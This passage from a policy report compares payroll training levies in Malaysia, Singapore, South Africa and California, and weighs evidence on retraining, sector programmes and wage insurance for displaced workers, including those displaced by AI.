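The committee also criticised how HRD Corp bought property. The auditor-general found that the agency changed 20 of its 30 performance targets for 2020 to 2022 without its board's approval, which makes its own reports of success hard to trust.

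The losses were small compared with the control failures. In March 2024 the investments were worth RM3.84 billion, slightly more than the agency had invested. Sinar Daily's *What the Auditor General found in HRD Corp's operations* reports unrealised losses of RM49 million on 29 transactions, about 1% of the total. Workers probably lost more because the money was not spent on training. An agency that invests whatever employers leave unclaimed also has less reason to help small firms claim, although HRD Corp says it has since made claims simpler.

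HRD Corp's chairman acknowledged shortcomings and said the agency had tightened its investment approvals. The Star's *HRD Corp has addressed A-G's findings, says chairman* (2024) noted that the first statement did not address the committee's findings on high-risk investments. The human resources ministry ordered an independent audit and reported the agency to the Malaysian Anti-Corruption Commission, which cleared the agency's management of wrongdoing in December 2024. Because that decision dealt with possible offences, it did not settle whether the agency should have been investing the money in this way.

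### The call to stop collecting

After the audit, one member of parliament asked the government to stop HRD Corp collecting levies, and others wanted employers to decide on their own training. Business associations asked to keep the levy. Hawati (2024) argued in *Halting Training Levy Collection Risks Undermining Malaysia’s Talent Development*, written for the Khazanah Research Institute, that bad management was a reason to reform the agency and that ending the levy would undo three decades of work. Hawati backed the committee's proposal to turn HRD Corp into a statutory body under closer oversight, and wanted stricter checks on training providers and independent assessments of their courses.

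Hawati is right that an agency's failings do not show that a levy is useless. But employer accounts are poorly suited to giving small firms access to training they could not otherwise afford, which is part of the defence of the levy. A firm with ten employees on RM3,000 a month pays in RM3,600 a year and can take out no more than it has put in. Small firms were also the least likely to claim. Menkhoff found that the firms that left levy money unused were mainly those with fewer than 200 workers, and Gog and colleagues still describe underuse as common among smaller employers. When these firms forfeit their money, they finance whatever the agency does with it.

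Hawati's more promising idea is to spend part of the unclaimed money on freelancers, unemployed young people and women, who need training but have no employer account to pay for it. Malaysia has already moved partly in this direction with Program Latihan MADANI, which offers free-standing support to older people, people with disabilities, poorer households and small firms. Gog and colleagues describe its funding as redistributed levy money in one place and government money in another, so it is unclear how much employers contribute.

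When redundancies rose during the Asian financial crisis, the government suspended levy payments for six months from March 1998. It later resumed charging the industries that were still doing well, and set aside RM40 million so that exempted firms could keep training. A new fund for retrenched workers paid for more than 100 retraining courses, but Menkhoff does not report how many people took them or found work. The episode shows a basic weakness of paying for help for displaced workers out of a current charge on wages, because the government cut the charge just as more people needed retraining. A fund could cover such a gap with money saved in better years, which is the best argument for letting an agency invest unclaimed levies under proper supervision.

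### Singapore's pooled levy

Singapore introduced its levy in October 1979 because ministers wanted firms to replace low-wage work with machines and skills. The finance minister, Hon Sui Sen, described it as a tax on employers who made little effort to give up cheap labour or improve how they worked. The proceeds were meant to train employees, retrain workers who had lost their jobs, and help firms upgrade their technology.

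| | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Employers with at least ten Malaysian staff | Every employer, from the first employee |
| Charge | 1% of basic pay and fixed allowances | 0.25% of all pay, between S$2 and S$11.25 a month per employee |
| Workers counted | Malaysian citizens | Local and foreign workers, except domestic staff |
| Who chooses the training | The employer | The agency decides what to subsidise, and firms and individuals choose among approved courses |
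| Money an employer does not use | Forfeited after 24 months | No employer accounts, so nothing to forfeit |

The minimum and maximum make the levy fall more heavily on low pay. An employer pays S$2 a month for a part-timer on S$500, or 0.4% of the wage, but S$11.25 for someone on S$9,000, or 0.125%, because the levy doesn't apply to pay above S$4,500. Gog and colleagues say these limits build in progressivity, but that is true at most of how the money is spent. This design suited the 1979 plan. It would be a poor way to share the gains from AI, because it takes the smallest share of pay from employers of the best-paid staff and nothing from profits.

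Employers in Singapore pay the levy together with their contributions to the Central Provident Fund, the national savings scheme, so there is almost no extra paperwork. Gog and colleagues credit this arrangement with raising compliance. They give no figures, but the reasoning is sound, because an employer that already pays into the savings scheme would have to make a deliberate effort to avoid the levy.

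The money goes to the Skills Development Fund, which the government agency SkillsFuture Singapore runs. Employers are not entitled to get their payments back. The agency subsidises course fees and part of staff wages during courses, giving small firms the most help, and supports training for low-paid workers. Large employers with well-paid staff therefore help to pay for others' training, which Malaysia's accounts do not allow. The pool also avoids the rush to spend expiring money that Britain's levy encourages.

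Singapore's levy is at most S$135 a year for each employee, which could not pay for much alone. The state adds money from a Lifelong Learning Endowment Fund and other sources. Singapore is therefore a better example of public spending on training than of a levy that funds a training system by itself, and a country that copied only the 0.25% levy would get a much smaller system.

Gog and colleagues see an advantage in Malaysian employers choosing training that fits their work, and this demand has helped a market of specialised providers to grow. Singapore's model has a different strength, in their view, because the government can pay for skills that no single firm wants to finance yet. But Malaysian firms tend to choose short courses they can claim for, and they have no reason to train people for jobs elsewhere. In Singapore, officials may not know what firms need, and in 2025 the country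 introduced a system for signalling which skills employers want. Small firms there still use structured training less than large ones, even though every employer pays the levy.

Pooling matters most to people between jobs, because Singapore's agency can spend on them directly. Gog and colleagues list career conversion programmes, extra subsidies for people in mid-career, support for jobseekers, and SkillsFuture Credit, the country's lump-sum training credit. They say the levy pays for all or part of these programmes. Some are place-and-train schemes, in which an employer hires a career changer and then trains them for the job. This avoids a problem with ordinary retraining, where people finish a course and find that nobody is hiring. But these schemes can help only as many people as employers will take.

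Several programmes cover digital skills, and the agency can redirect its subsidies as AI changes which skills are in demand. But its officials, like France's committees, have to guess which occupations will last.

Gog and colleagues did not assess the effectiveness of any country's system, so their work does not show whether Singapore's trainees earn more as a result. SkillsFuture Singapore requires trainees to complete a course evaluation and an outcome survey, and it asks employers and individuals each year how satisfied they are. These surveys can expose bad courses, but they have no comparison group, which can matter a great deal. In a Thai study of more than 9,000 people, the wage gap between trained and untrained workers shrank by 84% when researchers matched trained workers with similar untrained ones.

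## South Africa's skills levy and its sector authorities

South African employers pay a levy of 1% of payroll, the same rate as most Malaysian employers, but they can count on getting back only a fifth of it. Most of the money goes to sector education and training authorities (SETAs), public bodies that each cover one part of the economy, such as construction or insurance. Employers' organisations, unions and the government share the seats on the SETAs' boards.

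In principle, South Africa's system suits displaced workers better than Malaysia's employer accounts do, because a sector authority (SETA) can pay to train people who have no employer. It also shows whether single-industry bodies are cheap to run, as Gospel and Casey found they were in Britain.

### What happens to one rand

Only employers with a payroll above 500,000 rand a year owe the levy. The table shows where each rand of it goes. It draws on *SETA Grant Regulations 2022* (2023), a summary by merSETA, the manufacturing and engineering authority, and on *Workshop on business' role in shaping the revised SETA Grant Regulations* (2021), NEPAD's report on an employers' meeting.

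| Share | Who receives it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | National Skills Fund | Training projects the government chooses, and apparently up to 2% for the tax authority's collection costs |
| 20 cents | The employer, if it files a training plan and report | Refund, called the mandatory grant |
| 49.5 cents | Employers, colleges and learners the SETA selects | Discretionary grants |
| 10.5 cents | The SETA | Running costs |

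A firm with a payroll of R1 million therefore pays R10,000 and can get R2,000 back. To claim, it must file a training plan and a report on the training it has run, normally by 30 April. The refund does not rise with the amount of training, so it encourages firms to file the paperwork more than to train. To get more than R2,000, the firm has to persuade its SETA to award it a discretionary grant.

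A SETA can spend up to 13% of the money it receives on running costs, or about 15 cents for every rand it can give out in grants. In France, running costs made up 3% of the cost of personal accounts in 2024 and 9% of the cost of career-change leave, where committees vet every applicant. The comparison is rough, because the South African figure is an allowance and not a record of spending, and SETAs also research skills shortages and check the quality of training. But the allowance doesn't include the time employers spend on plans, reports and applications.

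Cutting this overhead is hard. At the employers' meeting in July 2021, the consultant Florus Prinsloo proposed reducing the allowance to 8.5% of the levy, with smaller boards and quality checks moved to a national council. The same plan set aside another 1.5% for research that SETAs now fund from their allowance, so the total would have fallen only to 10%. The regulations that merSETA summarises, which the government published in January 2023, would instead raise the allowance to 11%. They may never have taken full effect. In May 2025 the minister was still extending the deadline for refund claims under the 2012 regulations, according to *Extensions to the Workplace Skills Plan (WSP) and Annual Training Report* (2025), a notice from INSETA, the insurance authority.

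### Why small firms see a tax

The best evidence on firm size comes from *The success of learnerships?* (Rankin, Roberts and Schöer, 2014), which uses a World Bank survey of mostly manufacturing firms from 2007 and 2008. The survey recorded which firms used SETA-accredited training, a rough guide to which ones get levy money back. Among firms with 10 to 19 employees, 13% used accredited training, compared with 44% of firms with 200 to 999. Small firms were less likely to train at all, and those that did were less likely to use accredited courses.

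A few days of a manager's time on the forms could cost the firm with the R1 million payroll much of its R2,000 refund. Rankin and colleagues add that the boards may favour large firms, because the employers' organisations and unions that sit on them mostly represent large firms. A small business that does not belong to an employers' organisation has no representative on the board.

Rankin and colleagues also call the levy regressive, because wages are a bigger share of a small firm's output. This is true, but the amounts are small and matter much less than the uneven use of the money. Labour costs as a share of output are 3.8 percentage points higher in a firm with ten employees than in a similar firm with 500, so a 1% levy costs the smaller firm about R3,800 more for every R10 million of output.

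Rankin and colleagues' objection to taxing pay is stronger for a policy about automation, because a levy on wages makes workers more expensive relative to machines and so slightly encourages firms to replace them. They would rather fund training through general taxation or tax incentives for firms that train.

### The fight over the refund

Employers used to get half of their levy back. In November 2009 control of the sector authorities (SETAs) passed from the labour department to the higher education department, according to *FET colleges, Setas to put students on workplace placements* (2009) from SAnews, the government's news agency. The new minister, Blade Nzimande, wanted to use the money to do more for young people and public colleges.

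In SAnews' *Minister quells Seta concerns* (2011), Nzimande complained that the SETAs held R9.1 billion and were spending it largely on private consultants, that some board members' companies won contracts from their own SETA, and that 20,000 people trained the year before were at home without work. Rankin and colleagues put payroll tax receipts at about R10 billion in 2011/12, so the R9.1 billion was more than a year's worth of the SETAs' 80% share.

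The 2012 regulations cut the refund from 50% to 20% of the levy and moved the SETAs' unspent surpluses to the National Skills Fund. At 2011/12 receipts, the cut cost employers up to R3 billion a year. Business Unity South Africa (BUSA), the main employers' federation, challenged the changes in the Labour Court and won in 2015. Mining Weekly's *BUSA Wins Court Case Against Minister of Higher Education* reports that the court struck down both changes with effect from 31 March 2016. The court found that the minister had not consulted the National Skills Authority, the statutory advisory body, and had no power to move the surpluses. It also called the smaller refund irrational. SEIFSA, a federation of metal and engineering employers, explains that this was because the cut would not help achieve the law's training objectives.

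The minister then issued the 20% rule again. In October 2019 the Labour Appeal Court held that this second version was also irrational and had no legal justification, according to Juta's *Highlights of the Industrial Law Reports* (2020), a legal publisher's digest. At the 2021 meeting BUSA complained that the department had not complied with the judgment, and employers still did not get the 50% refund, because the 2023 regulations kept it at 20%. Norton (2022), an employment lawyer, argues in *Skills Development Levies* that the department has taken money that Parliament raised to train the workforce and used it mainly for colleges and universities.

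The government's legal case was weak, but the courts were not deciding which use of the money trains more people. A 50% refund would mostly benefit the large firms that file claims, many of which would train anyway, and it would not help people without a job. Employers disagree about the refund, and many at the 2021 meeting argued for larger discretionary grants because these give small firms a better chance of getting back more than they paid in.

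Prinsloo suggested a compromise in which the refund would rise from 20% for firms that spend 1% of payroll on training to 50% for those that spend more than 5%. This would pay very little for extra training. A firm with a payroll of R10 million would have to spend over R400,000 more on training to collect another R30,000. Most of the money would therefore go to firms that already train heavily.

Unions influence the sector authorities mainly through their boards, and INSETA's board had six labour members in 2025. Prinsloo's plan would also have had unions or other staff representatives confirm each firm's training report before the firm received a refund, making it harder to claim for courses that never happened.

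### Do learnerships lead to jobs?

The best-known use of SETA money is the learnership, which combines classroom teaching with paid work, usually for a year, and ends in a national qualification. A firm decides what skills it needs, applies to its SETA for a grant, chooses an accredited provider and recruits the learners. The firm does not have to keep them on afterwards. The programme began in 2001, and in practice it is open only to people aged 16 to 35.

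In the first large study, the Human Sciences Research Council, a public research institute, followed people who enrolled in 2005 and interviewed them in 2007 and 2010. Two years after enrolling, 65% had finished and 15% had dropped out. Of those who finished, 86% had a job, and nine in ten of these jobs were permanent. But the 86% includes some learners who already worked for the firm that trained them. Among learners who had been unemployed, 43% of those on low-skill courses, the largest group, found work, compared with 76% of those on medium-skill courses.

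The study had no comparison group, and firms tend to pick learners who are already easier to employ. Rankin and colleagues found that young people with the *matric*, the school-leaving certificate, were 2.3 percentage points more likely to complete a learnership between 2009 and 2011 than those without it. That gap is large, since only 2.5% of everyone surveyed completed one in those years.

To deal with selection, Rankin and colleagues used a survey of young Black South Africans who were interviewed every year from 2009 to 2012. The participants were aged 20 to 24 at the start and lived in or around Johannesburg, Durban and Polokwane. The researchers used regression to compare people who had completed a learnership with those who had not, allowing for age, sex, schooling and area. They also used matching to compare each learner with people who had similar characteristics in 2009, including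 whether they had a job and how many people in their household were earning.

In 2011 people who had completed a learnership were about 4 to 8 percentage points more likely to be in work, depending on the method, but neither result was statistically significant. By 2012 the difference was close to zero. Learners were no more likely to have been promoted. Employed learners appeared to earn about a quarter more in 2012, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no gain.

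Rankin and colleagues conclude that the benefit fades quickly and that learnerships may only move people to the front of the queue for existing jobs, but their sample is too small to be sure. Only about 60 people in the survey had completed a learnership in the period, and the margin of error on the employment estimates is at least 12 points either way, so the study could have missed a lasting gain of 10 points, or a loss. But matching cannot account for motivation or for what recruiters see in interviews, so the estimates probably overstate the programme's benefit. In the firm survey, firms that used SETA-accredited training did not clearly add jobs faster than others between 2005 and 2008.

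### Audits and the reform of 2025 and 2026

The SETAs' finances have improved little since Nzimande's complaints. In August 2025 the government placed the construction and services SETAs under administration, where both are due to stay until 31 January 2027. The current minister, Buti Manamela, told Parliament that both received qualified audit opinions for 2025/26, meaning that the auditors could not accept parts of their accounts (SAnews, *Manamela seeks accountability from SETAs under administration*, 2026).

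| 2025/26 | Construction SETA | Services SETA |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | R914 million | R2.5 billion |
| Spending | R1.25 billion | R1.9 billion |
| Balance | Deficit of R336 million | Surplus of R562 million |

The construction SETA's cash fell from about R1 billion to R607 million, and it still owes large sums in promised grants. The services SETA, by contrast, has money left over, partly because its programmes ran late. Meanwhile, students waited for bursaries they needed to register or pay rent. Malaysia's agency also built up money that employers had paid for training.

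The construction SETA has also built up R956 million of irregular spending, more than a year's revenue. This spending broke the rules, but it was not necessarily all lost. The clearer losses are R15.75 million paid for an artisan training project that did not deliver the intended benefits and R13.26 million paid for a biometric attendance and payment system that never fully worked. Together these equal about a quarter of what the 10.5% allowance would give the SETA in a year. The SETA still met 58 of its 68 performance targets.

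These are two troubled authorities, so their figures are a poor guide to the whole system. But the government had intervened in the construction SETA before, when Nzimande tried to put it under administration and the Labour Appeal Court eventually upheld the move, according to the South African Government's *Outcome of Labour Appeal Court decision involving Construction Education and Training Authority*. Manamela has warned of a cycle in which a board fails, an administrator takes over, a new board arrives and the government has to step in again.

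Manamela's reform so far consists mostly of new boards and closer supervision. In July 2026, SAnews' *Manamela calls for governance reset at SETAs* (2026) reported that the National Skills Authority would get a larger role and that SETAs would face quarterly performance reviews. Manamela told the new boards that the government would judge them partly on how well they support workers adapting to technological change. The SETA best placed to fund AI training is the one for media and information technology. Also in July, after senior executives resigned, Manamela asked the National Skills Authority to investigate it, as SAnews' *MICT SETA governance concerns referred to skills authority* (2026) describes.

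The supervisors also have problems. The Auditor-General has questioned how the higher education department appointed SETA board members. The department says that the audit is not finished and that it cannot have broken requirements that do not exist (SAnews, *Department engages Auditor-General on SETA board appointments*, 2026). In October the Labour Court blocked Manamela's attempt to scrap the appointment of a chief executive for the National Skills Fund (Goni, *Labour Court halts Manamela’s bid to readvertise National Skills Fund CEO post*, 2026). Trainees on one of the programmes the fund is accountable for have complained of late stipends and missing tools. The department is considering a wider overhaul of the SETAs but has not committed to one.

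Ministers also want to change how they measure success. Manamela told Parliament that enrolling a learner does not mean that the learner qualified or found work, according to SAnews' *Skills funding must be measured by learner outcomes* (2026). The deputy minister, Yusuf Cassim, wants to judge SETAs by employment. SAnews' *SETAs urged to measure skills training by employment outcomes* (2026) puts South Africa's unemployment rate at 33.6%, and at 47.4% among people aged 15 to 34. Tracking learners into work would be better than counting certificates, but a SETA could then raise its score by choosing learners who were likely to find jobs anyway. Learnerships would have scored very well on that measure, since 86% of their graduates were in work.

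## What retraining has done for displaced workers in the United States

The levies in Britain, Quebec and Malaysia mostly fund training for people who already have jobs. Those in France and South Africa reach some jobseekers, but the evidence that the training got them work is weak. The United States has hardly any training levies, but it has much better evidence on what retraining does for people who have lost their jobs. Researchers have linked training records to decades of earnings data. Several programmes have also offered places by lottery, so researchers can compare applicants who got a place with those who didn't.

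### California's training tax

California's Employment Training Panel closely resembles the levy-grant schemes in other countries. The state created the agency in 1982, after a series of plant closures, to move unemployed people into jobs quickly. Employers pay a tax of 0.1% on the first $7,000 of each employee's yearly wages, or at most $7 per employee. The tax raised $121 million in the 2024–25 financial year, according to the panel's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2026).

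To get money back, a firm proposes a training plan, alone or through a trade association, union training trust or similar body. The panel, whose members represent employers, workers and the public, votes on the plan. The state pays for trainees who complete the hours, keep a job for 90 days afterwards and earn at least a set wage. This is stricter than Britain's rule for short courses, under which the provider receives full payment once the learner passes.

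The table shows who received training under the contracts that ended in 2024–25. New hires are people who were unemployed when their training began.

| | Existing staff | New hires |
|---|---|---|
| People trained | 53,067 | 335 |
| Money paid | $64.0 million | $1.7 million |
| Average payment per person | $1,207 | $4,990 |
| Average hourly pay afterwards | $39.76 | $23.24 |

Unemployed people made up 0.6% of the trainees and received 2.5% of the money. Almost a quarter of the unemployed trainees came through a single contract with the City and County of San Francisco, whose CityBuild academy prepares people for the building trades. The tax began as help for displaced workers, but it now almost entirely funds training for people who already have jobs, many of them well paid.

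The money seems to have been diverted gradually, as the state widened the agency's purpose to include helping firms compete with rivals elsewhere and employers who knew the system kept applying. The Employment Training Panel's *Panel Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that 73% of the proposals at its August 2025 meeting came from repeat contractors. Firms with more than 250 staff were a third of the businesses served but employed 58% of the trainees. Applied Materials, a chip-equipment maker with 33,000 employees, received $749,455 to train 890 people. It is hard to believe a company of that size needed the money to train them, so deadweight is probably high.

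The scheme is also expensive to run. Collecting the tax and running the programme cost about $20 million in 2024–25, or 18 cents for every dollar committed to training. South Africa's sector authorities may spend about 15 cents on administration for every rand they can give out in grants.

The Employment Training Panel's *2023-24 Annual Report* (2025) says that trainees' pay rose by an average of $2.62 after training, but some of them would have had a rise anyway. *CAAL-Skills* (Rothstein, Santillano and colleagues, 2022) matched trainees who started in 2015–16 and had been in work continuously for over a year with people who had used the state's job-search service two years earlier and had since found steady work. The two groups had similar earnings over the previous four years. Between about a year and a half and three years after training began, the trainees earned $1,005 (6%) more per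 quarter than the comparison group. Men gained 7.1% and women 4.0%.

Rothstein and colleagues call this result only suggestive, with good reason. The gap opened mainly because the comparison group's earnings started to fall at the moment of comparison, while the trainees' earnings stayed level. Some people in the comparison group may not have fully recovered from losing a job two years before. The trainees' pay had also risen by about 40% in the four years before their course, so firms may have been choosing staff whose careers were already advancing. The study has no estimate for the unemployed trainees.

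### The federal programmes

People who lose a job after many years often take a lasting pay cut. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, uses Becker's idea of specific skills to explain why the loss grows with years in the job. Retraining is meant to replace those skills with ones other employers will pay for.

The main federal help comes through local job centres. The Dislocated Worker programme serves people who have lost their jobs, or expect to, through no fault of their own. Everyone on it can get advice, and some also get money for a course. Rothstein and colleagues compared Californians who received training with similar people who had used only the job-search service. Those who trained were 11.6 percentage points more likely to be in work in a given quarter and earned 20.2% more. These groups were better matched than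 those compared for the state's training tax, because both groups were looking for work at the same time and their earnings had followed the same path.

However, as with South Africa's learnerships, matching cannot account for motivation, and counsellors may prefer to spend training money on the most motivated people. Only assigning the help at random is sure to remove this problem.

The Department of Labor commissioned a randomised trial of the programmes under the Workforce Investment Act, the law in force until 2014. Job centres in 28 areas divided tens of thousands of adults and dislocated workers into three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get one-to-one help from staff with planning and job search. The third could get all of this and money for training. Over the next two and a half years, people with access to one-to-one help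 earned more than people with only basic services. Also having access to training money brought no measurable further gain.

Critics took this as proof of failure, and the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Federal Job Training Fails Again* calls the programmes a waste of taxpayers' money. This goes too far, because the staff help seems to have worked, and it costs much less than a course. The result for training is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many people in the other two groups found courses through community colleges or other grants. If a course raised earnings by $3,000 a year, and the offer of money raised the share of people who took one from 30% to 40%, the average gain across everyone offered the money would be only $300, which a survey could easily miss.

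The trial shows that adding training money to the existing system had little effect, but not that the courses were worthless. The Californian estimate instead compares people who trained with people who mostly did not, and it is probably too high. The trial is the better guide for a government deciding whether to spend a new levy this way, because the government would also be adding money to a system in which people can already find some training.

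### Help for workers displaced by trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance is closer to what governments might offer workers displaced by AI, because it singles out one cause of job loss and gives generous help. When a plant closed or laid off staff, the workers could petition the Department of Labor. If an investigator found that imports or a move abroad had caused the job losses, the workers could train full-time for up to two years, and sometimes longer, while drawing extended unemployment benefits. Congress let the programme's authority lapse in 2022.

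Trade Adjustment Assistance had a poor reputation. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites a 2012 evaluation and three earlier ones, none of which found that the programme improved people's prospects. Park's *Does Occupational Training by the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Really Help Reemployment* (2011) found that only 37.5% of trainees went on to work in the occupation they had trained for. In California, Rothstein and colleagues found that trainees were 8.8 percentage points more likely to be in work than similar jobseekers but earned no more. That estimate is based on several hundred people, who stayed in the programme for almost five quarters on average. The follow-up ended after three years, which may have been too early to capture the full effect.

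The most persuasive study of the programme, Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (2018), finds a more favourable result. The department assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved many more than others. Whether workers got help therefore depended partly on who handled their petition, which had nothing to do with their skills or motivation. Hyman estimated the programme's effect by comparing workers whose cases went to lenient and strict investigators.

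Hyman followed about 300,000 displaced workers. Over ten years, those whose petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance succeeded earned about $50,000 more in total than those whose petitions were denied, because they were more likely to work and earned more when they did. The difference in annual pay shrank over time and was gone by the tenth year, so the program did not permanently restore their earning power.

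Hyman's study deserves more weight than the earlier evaluations because it better accounts for differences between people who train and people who don't, and it follows them for longer. But its result comes from borderline petitions, on which investigators might disagree, and may not apply to plants where trade plainly caused the job losses. It also measures the combined effect of courses and income support. Hyman finds signs that the lasting gains came more from the training than from the cash, though the cash probably allowed many people to stay on a long course. France's career-change leave also supports people's incomes while they train, and most of its budget goes to replacing wages.

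Investigators would find it much harder to attribute job losses to AI than to imports. Import records can show that foreign goods replaced a factory's output, but a firm that cuts its accounts department may be reacting to software, weak sales or a merger, and often to several of these. A programme that requires proof that AI caused the loss would spend a lot on deciding cases and refuse many people in the same position as those it helped.

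### Training aimed at one industry

The largest earnings gains have come from sector programmes, which train people for specific occupations in an industry that is hiring locally, such as health care, IT or manufacturing. Community organisations run most of them. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised trials of eight such programmes, with 6,465 participants. Each programme screened its applicants, and researchers then chose at random which of the successful applicants could have a place.

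| Trial | Length of training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain measured | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, four providers | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% | 12%, after six to seven years | $4,459 to $7,527 |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study, three providers | mostly 2 to 20 weeks | 29% | not measured | not given |
| Year Up, for ages 18 to 24 | a year, half of it an internship | 39% | 34%, in year 5 | $23,135 |
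| Project Quest, San Antonio | one to three years | none, as most were still studying | 15%, in year 11 | about $10,500, without the colleges' own costs |

These percentages compare everyone offered a place, including people who dropped out, with everyone refused one. The costs for WorkAdvance and Year Up are net of what the control group's services cost. At Per Scholas, an IT trainer in New York and the strongest provider in WorkAdvance, people offered a place earned $28,661 more over five years, at a net cost of $4,459 each. Only the Project Quest trial tracked people for more than ten years. It still found a gain of 15% in year 11, whereas the gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance had disappeared by the tenth year.

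Most of the lasting gain came from better jobs. WorkAdvance raised the share of people in work by about 5 percentage points in the second year. That gain had disappeared by the fifth or sixth year, but the gain in earnings remained. Year Up raised the share of young people who were working and earning at least $15 an hour from 15% to 46% within 18 months. These programmes try to move people into an industry that pays more, whereas federal job centres usually try to get them back into any suitable job.

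Screening is one reason for the difference. WorkAdvance providers required a certain level of reading and maths, and in some cases a high-school diploma. Applicants also had to pass checks such as a drug test and attend interviews and introductory sessions, which weeded out people who were unlikely to finish. The results therefore apply only to people who would pass the screening, although it cannot have inflated the measured gains directly, because both the trainees and the control group had passed it. Screening may also be part of how the programmes work, because an employer who would not normally consider someone without a degree may trust a provider that has already tested the applicant.

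The providers' ties to employers also help. In Milwaukee, an association of employers and unions designs courses at firms' request. Per Scholas taught computer repair and refurbishment in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills by the 2010s. Trials found that it raised earnings by 35% in the earlier period and 26% in the later one. Staff also keep in touch with trainees and their employers after placement, which can stop a problem with childcare or a supervisor from leading to a resignation.

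Trainees in sector programmes also leave with a credential that other employers recognise. In WorkAdvance, Per Scholas raised the share of people with a relevant certificate from 8% to 54%. Katz and colleagues connect this to firms' fear of poaching, which discourages them from teaching skills that workers could take to a competitor. A provider that isn't tied to any one firm doesn't have this concern. This is a reasonable argument for funding sector programmes from a levy on the industry that hires the graduates, though none of the programmes in these trials depended on a levy.

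Katz and colleagues can separate training from the other services only indirectly. Two of the WorkAdvance providers began by placing people in jobs quickly and later switched to training them first. The results suggest that screening and help with placement would not have been enough without training. But the providers changed other things as they gained experience, and the local job market changed too.

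### How far sector programmes can grow

The trials contain some encouraging evidence on expansion. Two of the four WorkAdvance providers, in Tulsa and north-east Ohio, built essentially new programmes for the trial, and both raised earnings by at least 12% in the second year. So a provider doesn't need twenty years of local experience to run an effective programme. But St. Nick's Alliance in New York, which had ten years' experience of vocational training, followed the same model and achieved little, and it was the most expensive of the four. A government that multiplied the number of providers would get some like Per Scholas and some like St. Nick's, and would not know in advance which was which.

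The number of vacancies also limits what retraining can do. If a hospital has 20 openings, training 20 more people may only change who gets them. A randomised trial does not detect this and can exaggerate the benefit, because the people who lose out may be in the control group. Katz and colleagues cite an experiment by Crépon and others in France that varied how many young jobseekers in each area received help with their search. Where unemployment was high, much of the gain came at the expense of other jobseekers, but there was little sign of this where unemployment was low. Sector programmes reduce the risk by choosing occupations that are short of workers. If AI reduced hiring in many occupations at once, fewer would be short of workers.

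The trainees also differ from the office workers whom AI is most likely to displace. They were mostly people on low incomes without a degree, and few had a good job to lose. More than three-quarters were Black or Hispanic. WorkAdvance raised the share of people earning over $30,000 a year by about 6 or 7 percentage points after five or six years. Earning that much is a real improvement for someone who had been earning $15,000, but a bookkeeper who had been earning $50,000 could complete the same course, get the same job and still be much worse off. No trial has tested whether these programmes would raise the earnings of experienced workers by a similar percentage.

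### Topping up pay instead

Many displaced workers end up in a worse-paid job, and wage insurance makes up part of the difference in cash. The best-studied version was an option within Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers aged 50 or over. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, the government paid up to half of the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, and the worker did not have to take a course. The total could not exceed $10,000, so someone who had earned $40,000 and took a job at $30,000 would get $5,000 a year and reach the limit at the end of the second year.

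The subsidy is meant to encourage workers to accept a new job sooner, as well as to replace income. A worker who used to earn $40,000 may turn down offers of $30,000 for months, while savings run out and employers grow suspicious of the gap in their work history. With the subsidy, the $30,000 job pays $35,000 for two years. The risk is that people take poor jobs too quickly and are stuck in them when the money stops.

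*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used the age limit to test this. A worker who lost a job soon after turning 50 could claim, while a slightly younger colleague, who would otherwise have similar prospects, could not. Earnings can also change around that age for other reasons, so the paper checked the pattern among workers whose petitions the department had refused, who could not claim at any age. People eligible for the insurance were more likely to be in work in the first two years and earned about $18,000 more in total over four years, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The feared trap did not appear, at least over that period.

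Hyman and colleagues also calculate that the scheme paid for itself, even on cautious assumptions, because people who return to work sooner draw fewer benefits and pay more tax. This result depends on what the scheme is compared with. Workers under 50 could get help only by enrolling in a long course, with extended benefits while they studied, which is expensive. In a country or state where unemployment benefit ends after six months, there would be less to save, and the same insurance might not cover its cost.

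The study doesn't show that wage insurance is generally better than training, because the older workers could choose between the two and the younger ones could only train. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the programme in Virginia, found that wage insurance and training may have had similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If that is right, wage insurance has the advantage, because it costs the government at most $10,000 a person and doesn't keep anyone out of work for a year or two. It seems especially suitable for people in their fifties, who have fewer working years left to recover the cost of a long course.

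Wage insurance pays nothing to people who cannot find a job, and it does little for someone who could move into a better occupation after a year's study. A sensible scheme would probably offer both wage insurance and retraining, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did for its older workers.

### Plans for workers displaced by AI

Little evidence exists yet on retraining people whose occupations are exposed to AI. The most direct comes from *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, a 2025 New York Fed paper by Hyman, Benjamin Lahey, Karen Ni and Laura Pilossoph. It covers 1.6 million periods of participation in federal programmes between 2012 and 2023. It compares people who trained with similar people who received only help with job search. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, but about 25% less than workers from less exposed occupations. Among the highly exposed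 workers, those who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained 29% less than those who chose more general courses.

This is a reason not to assume that people displaced by AI should learn to work with it. But the comparison relies on matching, so, like the Californian estimates, it may overstate the gains from training. Nearly all of these people also trained before employers had widely adopted tools such as ChatGPT, and the gains were concentrated in recent years, when employers were short of staff. The gains could be smaller in a weak job market, when a transition fund would be needed most.

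Proposals have gone further than the evidence. *Resilient by Design*, by the economist Ioana Marinescu, proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would combine longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Marinescu considers this suitable if AI raises unemployment temporarily. If AI leaves large numbers of people permanently without work, Marinescu proposes an income guarantee instead, because encouraging people to look for jobs makes little sense when there are too few. A training levy has the same limit, since retraining and wage insurance both depend on employers hiring.

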